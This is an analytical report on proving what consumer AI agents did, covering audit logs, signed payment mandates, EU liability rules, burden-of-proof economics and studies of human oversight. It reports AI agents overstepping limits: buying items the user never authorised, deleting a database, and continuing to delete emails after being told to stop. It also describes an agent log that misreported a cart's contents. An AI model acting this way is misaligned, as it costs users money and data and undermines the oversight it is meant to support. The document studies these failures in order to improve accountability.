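### What signatures and timestamps add

A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key signed a particular text and that nobody has changed the text since. If the provider signs its log, an outsider can't alter it undetected, and the provider can't easily disown it. But the provider could rewrite the log and sign the new version. The signature is stronger evidence if the provider sends the buyer a signed receipt as soon as the agent acts, because the buyer can then check any later version of the log against the receipt.

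An outside timestamping service can do a similar job without involving the buyer. The provider sends it the latest code, and the service signs the code together with the time. A rewritten log would no longer produce that code. In the EU, a timestamp from a qualified service is legally presumed to show the correct date and time and that the data hasn't changed, which is much narrower than the English presumption about computers. The provider can still edit the log before requesting the timestamp, so if it requests one every midnight, it can change the 13:58 entry until then.

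### Why a second record-keeper matters

If the provider never logged an action, only someone else's record can reveal it. Zhao proves a version of this for claims such as "a person approves every external email". To be auditable, such a claim must specify the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for judging the claim against those records. An auditor can then find the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable.

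The proof builds on Zhao's point that different histories can leave identical records. If the agent could send an unapproved email and leave it out of its log, and no independent record would show that email, an auditor can never safely report that the claim is supported. Signing and chaining the log doesn't help, because omitting the email changes none of the entries. In Zhao's invented case, the log that was missing one email was signed and chained, and it passed verification.

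Contradicting a claim takes less evidence than proving it. One authenticated email is enough if the register of approvals is complete and has no approval for that email. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation for an email, but the separate server that issued permissions had no record of an approval, so the claim failed. A provider that wants to prove its agent always asks before buying would need independent evidence about every purchase, but a buyer can contradict the claim with one purchase that is missing from a complete list of approvals.

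Zhao also reports an experiment in which Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that the software running an agent kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28. The sample is small, but the result is what one would expect from the proof.

The proofs assume that the agent's side may leave actions out of its log but never invents them. Horizon shows why a court shouldn't rely on that assumption. Zhao's independent records come from other teams in the same firm, which might satisfy an internal auditor but not a customer. If Google's agent sends an email through Gmail, for example, Google keeps both records. The shirt buyer is better placed, because the shop and the bank have no reason to protect the provider. Zhao has not yet tested the method on real logs.

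Zhao leaves readers to discuss who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't show what happened. If a server loses an hour of approval records, an auditor would be wrong to report a violation, since the approval may have existed. Zhao would have the auditor report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. A court can't leave the dispute undecided, but it could use that finding. A provider that could have sent purchases through an independent record-keeper, and chose not to, has a poor claim to the benefit of the doubt against a user who had no such choice.

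### Google's signed mandates, step by step

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, known as AP2, gives several companies signed records of the same purchase. In the first version, which Google published in September 2025, a purchase with the user present works roughly as follows:

1. The agent turns the user's request into an intent mandate. This contains a description in plain language and can list permitted shops, products and an expiry date.
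2. The shop prepares a cart mandate with the items and price, and signs it. It can't later claim to have offered something else.
3. The user reviews the cart on a trusted device, such as a phone, and approves it. The device signs codes calculated from the cart and the payment details, which ties the approval to that exact purchase.
4. The bank and card network receive a payment mandate, which tells them that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

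If the user will be absent, they sign the intent mandate in advance, and the agent can then buy anything that meets the mandate's conditions. Without that signature, the user must confirm the cart.

The shirt buyer asked the agent only to search, so there should be no signed intent mandate or cart approval. If the shop and bank required one of them, the order would have failed. If it went through anyway, the missing signature would be strong evidence that the buyer never authorised it. The provider's record of an approval at 14:02 would carry little weight, because AP2 would have required a signature from the buyer's device.

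The result changes if the buyer had signed an intent mandate a week earlier that allowed the agent to buy shirts for up to $30. The signature would be genuine and the order would fit the limits. Unless the provider had cancelled the mandate or created a new one, the later instruction "do not buy it" would be only in the chat, and AP2 would have produced strong evidence that the buyer authorized a purchase they had told the agent not to make.

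The agent also writes the description that the user signs. It could change "find a shirt" to "find and buy a shirt", and a buyer used to approving things with a fingerprint might not notice. The provider should therefore keep the original request with the mandate, as Luitel recommends, so that an investigator can compare the two.

None of this exists if the agent opens the shop's website and pays with a saved card. The absence of a mandate then proves only that nobody used AP2. Luitel points out that the protocol also doesn't specify who bears the loss, how long each company must keep the records, or how anyone can retrieve them.

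### How Visa's scheme differs

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, mainly identifies the agent. An approved agent signs its requests to a shop, and the shop checks the signature against a public key. The signature covers the shop's address, the page and the time, and expires within minutes, so a thief can't copy it and use it at another shop. It also shows whether the agent is browsing or paying.

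In the shirt dispute, a signed payment request would show that the order came from the provider's agent and not from the buyer or a thief. If the agent had signed only browsing requests, the buyer could ask why the shop had accepted an order. But the signature can't prove what the buyer authorised, because it doesn't contain the buyer's instruction and the provider holds the key. A shop could use both AP2, which is better evidence of what the buyer authorised, and Visa's scheme, which is better evidence of who placed the order.

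### Standards that leave consumers until later

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper on agents' identity and permissions in February 2026. In it, NIST asks how an agent can prove its authority, how to connect that authority to a person, and how to produce records that others can verify. Luitel notes that the first phase would cover agents working inside organisations and exclude those from untrusted outside sources, though NIST may take up public-facing and individual agents later.

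This order is practical because a company that controls its own agents, mail server and permissions can make all three record the same identifier. Nobody has that control over a consumer's agent, a shop and a bank, which each have their own identifiers and retention periods. But consumers have the least power to fix this gap, so postponing the harder case leaves the most exposed users without a standard.

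Luitel outlines what such a standard could require. The provider would give each task a random reference that appears in every company's records, and sign an authorisation linking that reference to the user, the agent and the task's limits. The shop would check those limits at checkout. In the shirt example, the authorisation would prohibit buying, so the shop would refuse the order even though the agent had a valid access token. The user would get a receipt showing that the agent had tried to buy something and been blocked. This would prevent some disputes as well as record them, but every shop would have to install the check.

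Zhao notes that a draft internet standard for agents requires tamper-evident audit records but not an independent record of the same actions. A NIST draft on documentation covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no defined place to describe an approval step.

### The cost to privacy

Protecting a log from changes reveals very little about the user, whereas making it complete and intelligible can reveal a lot.

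| Technique | Unaltered | Complete | True | Intelligible | What others learn about the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain held only by the provider | Against people who can't rewrite the whole chain | No | No | No | Nothing |
| Provider's signature, with a copy for the user | Yes, once the user has the copy | No | No | No | Nothing, if only the user gets the copy |
| Outside timestamp | Yes, from that moment | No | No | No | The service sees a code and a time |
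| Second record-keeper | Exposes many changes | For actions that must pass through it | Confirms the action, but not the reason | No | Another company sees the action |
| Mandate signed by the user | Yes, for the mandate | No | Shows what the user signed, but not what they understood | Partly | Shops and payment companies may see the limits |
| Screenshots and plain-language receipts | No | No | Screenshots help to check the log | Yes | The provider stores page content, perhaps including other people's data |

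A timestamping service can't read a log entry from its hash, but it could sometimes guess the contents. If an entry could only be "approved" or "refused", the service could hash both words and see which hash matched. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

A chain that nobody may alter also seems to conflict with a user's right to have data deleted. The provider can avoid most of the conflict by storing the text separately and putting only its code in the chain. Deleting the chat then removes the text and the random number, and the chain still works. But the user can no longer prove what the text was unless they kept a copy.

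Checking one person's record also doesn't require access to everyone else's. The provider can arrange the codes as a tree, combining them in pairs until a single code represents the whole log. In a log of a million entries, the provider can then prove that a particular entry is included by disclosing it and about 20 codes, without revealing other users' entries.

A second record-keeper poses a greater privacy risk, because the information it receives is useful only if it can be read. A company that received records of every agent's actions would have a detailed account of people's shopping, messages and health appointments. Zhao suggests that it keep only the fields needed to decide the claim, with limits on access and retention. Luitel's task reference contains no name but could still let companies link a person's activities, so it should be short-lived and visible only to the companies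 involved in the task.

For an ordinary purchase, the shop's record can serve as a check on the provider while revealing almost nothing new to the shop, which already has to know about the order. Checking is harder when no other company needs to see the action, such as when an agent deletes files from the user's own laptop. A second log could be stored on another device the user owns. This would keep the files private, but in a dispute the provider could object that the user might have edited the log.

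## When should the provider have to prove that the agent acted properly?

A user who wants money back from the provider normally has to prove their case, even though the provider holds most of the evidence. Courts and legislators have made exceptions in other kinds of dispute. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU Court of Justice ruled on an employer whose pay system was so opaque that staff couldn't tell how it set their wages. Once an employee showed that women earned less than men on average, the employer had to prove that the system didn't discriminate. American banks have to prove that a customer authorised a disputed payment. Some European rules of this kind already cover AI agents.

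### Who has to prove that a digital service worked?

The EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 may help the shirt buyer most. It covers digital services that consumers pay for with money or, in most cases, with personal data. Under Article 12, if a business supplies a service continuously, such as a subscription to an agent, and a fault appears during the contract, the business must prove that the service was as it should have been. The consumer must help the business check whether the consumer's own device or software caused the problem.

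The buyer would produce the instruction and the order confirmation. The provider might reply that one mistaken purchase doesn't make the service faulty, because everyone knows that agents make mistakes. But the service must have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect. A business can offer less only if it specifically tells the consumer about the shortcoming and the consumer separately accepts it. A general warning deep in the provider's terms probably wouldn't be enough.

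The directive only requires the provider to fix the service, reduce its price or let the consumer cancel. National law decides whether the provider must also pay for the shirt. In Germany, a business that breaks a contract owes damages unless it proves that it wasn't at fault, so a German buyer might win without seeing the log.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive has more detailed rules on evidence, but it covers only certain kinds of harm. It makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it treats software, including cloud software, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A substantial update can bring an older agent under the directive.

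The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help with the shirt, the $900 payment or the $31,000 sponsorship. It wouldn't have helped Jason Lemkin either, because the database that Replit's agent deleted held business records.

Article 9 could help someone who asked an agent to remove duplicates from 20 years of family photos, only for the agent to delete every photo. The owner must first give the court enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The instruction and the empty folder should be enough. The court must then order the provider to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the provider to present the evidence in an understandable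 form if the cost is reasonable. The provider can also request evidence from the owner if it shows a need for it.

Article 9 requires claimants to show only that their claim is plausible, which is much easier than showing that it is probable. This eases the "Catch-22" that Cen and colleagues describe, in which claimants need the records to justify asking for them.

Under Article 10, the owner still has to prove that the agent was defective, that the photos had some value, and that the defect caused the loss. The court must presume some of these points in five situations.

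| What the owner shows | What the court presumes | How the provider could respond |
|---|---|---|
| The provider didn't disclose evidence as Article 9 required | The agent was defective | Prove by other means that it wasn't |
| The agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The agent was defective | Prove that the agent was still as safe as people were entitled to expect |
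| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | The agent was defective | Prove that the agent did what the owner had asked |
| The agent was defective, and this kind of defect typically causes this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage | Prove that something else, such as a failing disk, destroyed the photos |
| Even after disclosure, technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both | Contest the difficulty, or prove that the presumed fact is untrue |

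The directive's preamble gives a bottle that explodes in normal use as an example of an obvious malfunction. An agent that deletes every photo when asked to remove duplicates seems similar. One that deletes a few originals along with the copies would be harder to classify.

The last presumption was written with AI in mind. The preamble gives having to explain the inner workings of an AI system as an example of excessive difficulty. But the owner still has to show that a defect or causal link is "likely". That is a lower standard than usual in Germany, where the judge must normally be convinced. In Ireland, claimants already need to show only that something is more likely than not, so the presumption adds little unless "likely" means less than that.

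A provider can't avoid this liability through its terms, or reduce it because an outsider, such as the author of a malicious web page, also contributed to the damage.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims of carelessness. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presumed carelessness if the defendant refused. If a claimant proved that the defendant had broken a duty meant to prevent the damage, and the breach had probably influenced what the AI did, the court would also have presumed that the breach caused the AI's behaviour. For systems that were not high-risk, such as shopping agents, this second presumption would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

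In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. This made little difference to the shirt buyer, who has a contract with the provider, because the proposal covered only claims outside contract. Its disclosure rules also wouldn't have applied to a shopping agent, and the buyer would have had to prove carelessness before the presumption could apply.

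### Accidents that speak for themselves

Common-law courts have a much older way to help people who can't find out what went wrong. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window in Liverpool onto a man in the street. He couldn't say what anyone inside had done, but the court held that barrels don't normally fall out of windows unless somebody is careless. Lawyers call this reasoning *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

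American courts traditionally ask whether the accident is of a kind that rarely happens without carelessness, whether the defendant controlled whatever caused it, and whether the claimant played no part in causing it. If all three are true, a jury in most states may infer that the defendant was careless, but it doesn't have to.

In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. He had been unconscious, so he couldn't know which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him. The California Supreme Court held that all those who had been in charge of him could be required to explain their conduct. A user who gives an agent a task and closes the laptop is in much the same position, except that the user has played at least some part by writing the instruction.

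The doctrine has two weaknesses here. A single wrong purchase isn't clear evidence of carelessness, since even a careful provider's agent can make one. And under American negligence law, people usually can't recover purely financial losses, particularly from someone they have a contract with.

The inference of carelessness is stronger when ordinary software could have prevented the action. If the provider offers a setting that requires approval for every payment, a simple check outside the model can block any unapproved payment. A payment that goes through anyway suggests somebody built the check badly or left it out. In the UK, where providers owe consumers reasonable care and skill under the contract, a judge could use this reasoning even for a financial loss.

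### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. Article 26 covers software that makes contracts for consumers. According to the law firm William Fry in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), users would have to choose, when they first use an agent, whether it asks them to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a certain price), or none. They could change this setting at any time.

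If a shop pays the provider for suggesting a purchase, or the provider has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask the user for confirmation, whatever the setting. Article 26 excludes financial services, so it wouldn't apply if an agent took out a loan.

If the shirt buyer had chosen to confirm everything, an order without a confirmation would break Article 26. Any such breach would be unfair in itself, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), so the buyer wouldn't also have to prove that it distorted their choices.

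The buyer might still have to prove that there was no confirmation. Neither Legal 500 nor Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) mentions a special burden-of-proof rule in its account of Article 26. The omission is surprising because, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the Commission had asked for views on reversing the burden where consumers or authorities have disproportionate difficulty getting information.

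Several groups had asked for the burden of proof to be reversed. ECC-Net, a network of centres that help European consumers with cross-border disputes, wanted traders to keep records and prove that a customer had given informed consent. It was concerned about unwanted subscriptions, but its argument applies equally to a single unwanted purchase, such as a shirt. The DSA Observatory (2026), a research group, argued that once there are signs of an unfair practice, the trader should have to explain them and disclose the relevant evidence.

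Under the existing directive, a court or authority can require a trader to prove a factual claim about its product, and can treat the claim as false if the trader fails. If the new regulation keeps that power, a provider that advertises that its agent "always asks before buying" could have to prove it. The proposal is still a long way from being law, since the European Parliament and the Council have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the regulation enters into force.

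Card networks have put more responsibility on users. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, reports that Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make cardholders responsible for any actions of an "Agentic Payment Provider" and require that provider to keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days. Visa's rules can't override the legal limits on a cardholder's liability.

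### Who can prove it more cheaply?

In *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier (1997) make a basic economic argument that the law should place the burden of proof on whichever side results in the lower total cost of proof.

Suppose a user claims that an agent didn't follow its instructions, and the provider disagrees. Let p be the probability that the user is right, C the user's cost of proving it, and D the provider's cost of proving the opposite.

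If the user has the burden, users who are right pay C and win. Those who are wrong have nothing to show, so they save their money and lose. The average cost per dispute is pC. If the provider has the burden, it pays D when the user is wrong, and concedes when the user is right. The average cost is (1 − p)D. The right side wins under both rules, so the provider should have the burden if:

(1 − p)D < pC

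Suppose only one complaint in five is justified, so p = 0.2. The user would have to spend $2,000 on a lawyer and an expert, while the provider can retrieve the log for $20.

Provider has the burden: 0.8 × $20 = $16

User has the burden: 0.2 × $2,000 = $400

The provider should have the burden of proof, even though only one complaint in five is justified. With these costs, that remains true unless fewer than about one complaint in 100 is justified.

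The figures are invented, and the result depends on several assumptions:

- Both sides know who is right.
- The evidence is conclusive, and nobody can fake it.
- The disputed sum is large enough to be worth the cost of proof.
- The rule doesn't affect how many people complain or how carefully anyone behaves.

### What if the assumptions are wrong?

The third assumption is wrong for the shirt. Nobody spends $2,000 to recover $30, so buyers who bear the burden of proof give up. There are then no costs of proof, but one buyer in five wrongly loses $30, an average of $6 per dispute. Shifting the burden to the provider would correct those errors at a cost of $16 per dispute, which is not worthwhile unless it also leads providers to build better agents. The comparison of $16 with $400 applies only to larger claims, such as the $31,000 sponsorship.

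Users often don't know whether they are right, either. The sponsorship user may have forgotten an earlier message that allowed the agent to spend money. If users can't tell good claims from bad, everyone who sues has to pay for an investigation, which raises the average cost of putting the burden on the user from $400 to $2,000. Some users would pay for an investigation to recover $31,000, since a one-in-five chance of success is worth $6,200. They would give up if only $900 were at stake, because the same chance would be worth $180. Users' uncertainty therefore strengthens the case for putting the burden on the provider, which can look up the answer.

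However, the provider may not be able to tell from its log whether the user's teenager typed the instruction. In APA-OTS's *Digital Fairness Act stellt Handel vor rechtlichen Systemwechsel* (2026), the German e-commerce association bevh raises a similar problem with the Digital Fairness Act's advertising rules, which it says would require traders to prove that they didn't know an audience included vulnerable customers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes a narrower ban, on targeting people whom the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors, so bevh may be overstating the problem. But it is right that a business shouldn't have to prove facts it has no way to find out. The user should still have to prove who typed the instruction, and the provider should have to prove what the agent did next.

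Failure of the second assumption does the most damage, because the provider writes the log. If the provider could add "user approved" to any record for $20, it would win every case, and users with good claims would be no better off than before the burden shifted. Shifting the burden therefore works only if courts give little weight to log entries that no signed receipt or outside record confirms.

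A provider can also shape the log by leaving things out. Proof costs the user $2,000 partly because the provider chose what to record. Moving the burden of proof from users to the provider gives the provider more reason to keep a better log, because the log would then make its own defence cheaper rather than mainly help its opponents.

### Liability for destroying someone's proof

Ariel Porat and Alex Stein argue in *Liability for Uncertainty* (1997) that a person whose wrongful conduct destroys another's ability to prove a claim has caused a harm in its own right, which they call "evidential damage". A court could respond by shifting the burden of proof to the person responsible or by awarding compensation for the lost evidence.

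Suppose the provider carelessly lost the hour of the log in which the agent agreed to the sponsorship, and there was a 40% chance that the missing entries would have won the user's case. Under the ordinary rule, the user gets nothing. Shifting the burden of proof would give the user the full $31,000 unless the provider could prove its side some other way. Compensating the user for the lost evidence might instead give them 40% of that, or $12,400. The last result seems the fairest, but the estimate of what the missing entries would have shown would often be little more than a guess.

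Courts have reached similar results without adopting the theory. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), workers claimed unpaid wages, but their employer hadn't kept proper records of their hours. The US Supreme Court held that the workers needed only enough evidence for a reasonable estimate, which the employer then had to disprove. In the English case *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had failed to measure noise on its ships, and the Court of Appeal said that in such cases judges should treat a deafened worker's evidence generously. German law presumes that a doctor didn't carry out an important medical step if it is missing from the patient's file.

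None of these rules requires proof that anyone meant to hide evidence, though American federal courts do require it for their harshest penalties for lost electronic records. But all three rules depend on an existing duty to keep the record. Providers of consumer agents mostly have no such duty, so a court that followed these cases would first have to find one, while a legislature could create one.

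### Objections to shifting the burden

Providers will worry about false claims, because more people will make them if complaining is free and the provider has to disprove every complaint. In the example above, users are right in 200 of 1,000 disputes, and proof costs a total of $400,000 if users have the burden and $16,000 if the provider does. The number of false claims would have to rise from 800 to 20,000 before the provider's costs reached $400,000. Requiring users to submit the chat and the charge with each complaint would discourage many false claims.

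False claims that the log can't disprove are more worrying. If 5% of the original 800 made such claims, the provider would wrongly pay 40 people $31,000 each. But the ordinary rule denies valid claims whenever the records are missing. The provider, unlike users, can reduce these errors by keeping better records.

The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) objects that reversing the burden of proof would encourage "defensive over-compliance". Agent providers would probably record everything and keep it for years, including emails and medical appointments unrelated to any dispute. The objection is a good one if the law doesn't specify which records count, but the law can limit this by listing them: the user's instructions, the tool calls and their details, any approvals, and the model version. Providers could delete these records once the deadline for complaints had passed.

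Small providers face higher costs per dispute. A start-up that rents its model and has no legal department might spend $500 to answer a complaint. With p = 0.2 and C = $2,000, the provider's average cost would then be $400, the same as the user's. Above $500, by this calculation, it would cost less to leave the burden on the user. An exemption for small companies would be a crude answer, because a user loses the same amount whatever the size of the provider. It would be better to make the companies that supply models to start-ups also supply logging tools that produce the required records cheaply. Anthropic's transcripts for large customers suggest that this is feasible.

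The provider can use a user's vague instructions as evidence, which reduces the concern that users will write carelessly if the provider has to answer for the results. In Wagman's holiday example, the provider could produce the chat to show that the user never said how far from the beach was too far. The provider should have to prove what the agent did, but the user should still have to show that the agent broke a limit they had set. A court could also reduce compensation if the user had ignored a clear warning.

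The Brussels think tank CERRE warns in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* that without clear liability rules, consumers have little reason to trust agents with decisions and providers have little incentive to offer the service. Providers might therefore gain from a rule that costs them some money, although sales of agents so far suggest that many people will use them without such a rule.

### Four ways to shift the burden

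Legislators could combine these ideas in several ways. The table compares four of them with the ordinary burden of proof. It assumes that the provider is liable when a fault in its agent causes an unauthorised action, but not when something else causes it, such as a broken button on the shop's site.

| Design | The log shows that a fault in the agent caused the action | The log shows that the user approved | Important entries are missing | The log is complete but the cause is unclear |
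|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary burden | User wins, if they can get the log | Provider wins | Provider usually wins | Provider usually wins |
| Full reversal | User wins | Provider wins | User usually wins | User usually wins |
| Presumption when logs are missing | User wins, if they can get the log | Provider wins | User wins unless the provider has other proof | Provider usually wins |
| Duty to produce records first | User wins | Provider wins | Provider usually wins, unless the court penalises the gap | Provider usually wins |
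| No-fault refund below a set sum | User gets a refund | User gets a refund | User gets a refund | User gets a refund |

Fully reversing the burden of proof is the simplest option for users. The EU's flight compensation rules take roughly this approach. A passenger proves the booking and the cancellation or long delay, and the airline, which has the maintenance records, must prove that extraordinary circumstances caused it. An airline can usually find out why a plane was late, but a provider with a perfect log may still be unable to tell whether a malicious page or the model's own error led to a purchase. Under full reversal, the provider would have to pay in every such case, which is close to making it insure its users. This might be justified for irreversible actions that a basic approval check would have stopped, because the provider could have prevented the dispute by adding that check.

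A presumption based on missing logs is fairer to providers because they can avoid it by keeping good records. Chargeflow reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, opposes new laws on agents for now but has said that audit trails show what really happened. If so, a company without an audit trail shouldn't benefit from the gap. The presumption works only if the law defines what a complete log contains. The proposed AI AGENT Act could help because it would require the US standards agency to identify protocols for auditable records (DLA Piper, 2026).

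The presumption should also cover only what the missing entries could have shown. If the provider lost the record of approvals, the court should presume that the user approved nothing, but not that the model was defective.

Requiring the provider to produce records first does not change who bears the burden of proof. Once the user shows an instruction and an action that appears to contradict it, the provider has, say, 14 days to hand over the listed records. This would probably resolve more disputes than any of the other designs except refunds, because most disputes would depend on what the records show. Cen and colleagues note that when courts have compelled disclosure, clear flaws in a system have often led to settlements. But the duty doesn't help when a log was never written, so it needs to be backed by the presumption, much as Article 10 of the Product Liability Directive backs up Article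 9.

For a claim the size of the sponsorship, I expect combining those two to work best, with full reversal of the burden of proof kept for irreversible actions taken without a required approval.

No-fault refunds suit small purchases like the shirt. A provider would rather refund a purchase than investigate it when the price is less than the cost of proof. If proof costs only $20, contesting a $30 order would still be worthwhile. But if an employee has to read the log and write to an arbitrator, the cost could easily reach $100, and refunding every purchase below that amount would save both sides money. The buyer would have to return the shirt, and the provider could limit each account's refunds per year to discourage abuse.

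With refunds, unlike the other designs, nobody examines the log, so nobody learns why the agent bought the shirt. A provider that refunds thousands of small purchases should have to publish the number. Otherwise, a common fault could keep causing unwanted $30 purchases for years.

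## Can users oversee agents whose records they cannot read?

Providers expect users to supervise their agents. OpenAI, for instance, tells users in its terms to review what the agents do and report errors promptly. If the shirt buyer sued, the provider could argue that the buyer should have been watching. Whether that argument is fair depends on what people notice when they watch an agent and what they can do about it.

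To oversee an agent meaningfully, a user must be able to notice a wrong action, understand it, stop or undo it, and obtain redress, such as a refund or a correction. The table applies these four requirements to the shirt case and to an agent that deletes three originals while removing duplicates from thousands of family photos.

| Ability | Unwanted shirt | Three missing photos | Does it need the agent's records? |
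|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A parcel arrives | The owner may never find out | Only if the result is hard to see |
| Understand | The chat shows the instruction but not the cause | The owner can't tell whether the agent or the disk was at fault | Yes |
| Stop or undo | Return the shirt | Restore the photos from a backup | Not to stop it, but undoing it requires knowing what changed |
| Obtain redress | Prove the breach, or use a no-fault refund | Prove that the photos existed and that the agent deleted them | Usually, unless the provider pays without proof |

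Noticing an agent's mistake is of little use if the user can't stop it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and carried on when she told it to stop. She could already see what a log would have shown her, but she needed a stop button that worked outside the model.

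### Do people check before they approve?

Most of the evidence comes from programmers, whose agents may ask for permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of Claude Code, its coding agent, which at the time asked before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched off all approval requests in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among those with around 750 sessions.

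Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they had switched from approving every step to stepping in when something went wrong. That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't necessarily mean the user caught a mistake. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

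Six months later the company was much less hopeful about approvals. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably for harmless commands, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The company also hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

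A second AI checked the same commands and blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers caught only six that the AI missed, so using both would have stopped 943, less than one percentage point more than the AI alone. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most approvals with the automated check. Even so, the gap between the testers and the AI is too large to attribute to an artificial setting.

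In October the company said it would make the automated check the default in most Claude apps for individual and team subscribers. This could change what a log proves, because the provider can't easily claim that the user approved an action if the provider's own software approved it.

People who review code written by agents also seem to relax with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews in public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the agents' work in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

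Anthropic reports that when Claude Code presents a whole plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39% of the time. This is encouraging, although users may disagree with a plan over taste as well as safety. People probably think harder about one important question than about fifty mostly unimportant ones.

### What ordinary consumers approve

Yan's experiment is the most relevant to the shirt buyer, because it excluded people who work in the software industry. In August 2026, 113 American adults supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each proposal described the action in plain language, with the amount or recipient.

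Participants in one group had to approve every action, and on average they blocked 59.6% of the seven they hadn't requested. About a third approved the lounge pass, and about a third approved $12 of travel insurance. The group spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds per decision.

In a second group, an AI let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. It referred all seven unrequested actions, along with three necessary ones. The users then approved 46% of the unrequested actions, so the referrals only partly protected them.

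The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group did worst, blocking 97 of 245 unrequested actions (39.6%). Its members could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. People in all three groups reported a high level of control.

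Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Someone offered cheap travel insurance may decide to buy it, and nobody in the study was spending their own money. The comparison with the third group is also weaker because Yan filled that group with the last recruits instead of assigning people at random. But a log would show all these approvals as the user's consent. A court should accept a tap on "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" as good evidence of consent, but give much less weight to approval of a technical command when it was the fifty-first request the user had received that afternoon.

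In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent, but they noticed fewer of the manipulations, found the work more demanding and felt less in control. Several admitted they looked only at the item the agent had selected.

### Can people find the mistake in a log?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent doing everyday web tasks. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some knowledge of agents, so ordinary users might well do worse.

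In the first study, participants worked with the agent and could read its log and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six runs the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer.

Another participant asked for garlic puffs and fries with a pizza. The agent's log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Because the log itself was wrong, the participant could find the mistake only by looking at the cart.

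The second study compared ways of summarising the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Participants who missed an error often said the process looked reasonable.

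Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tested the log with the checklist added. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the checklist and 73% without it, a difference that means little with 12 people. They found errors faster with the checklist, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. A clearer display could therefore make a consumer less likely to complain about a mistake.

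Programmers have similar trouble with code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

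Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with agents made no measurable difference. If this holds for other kinds of work, a person who uses a shopping agent every day won't become good at checking it through practice alone.

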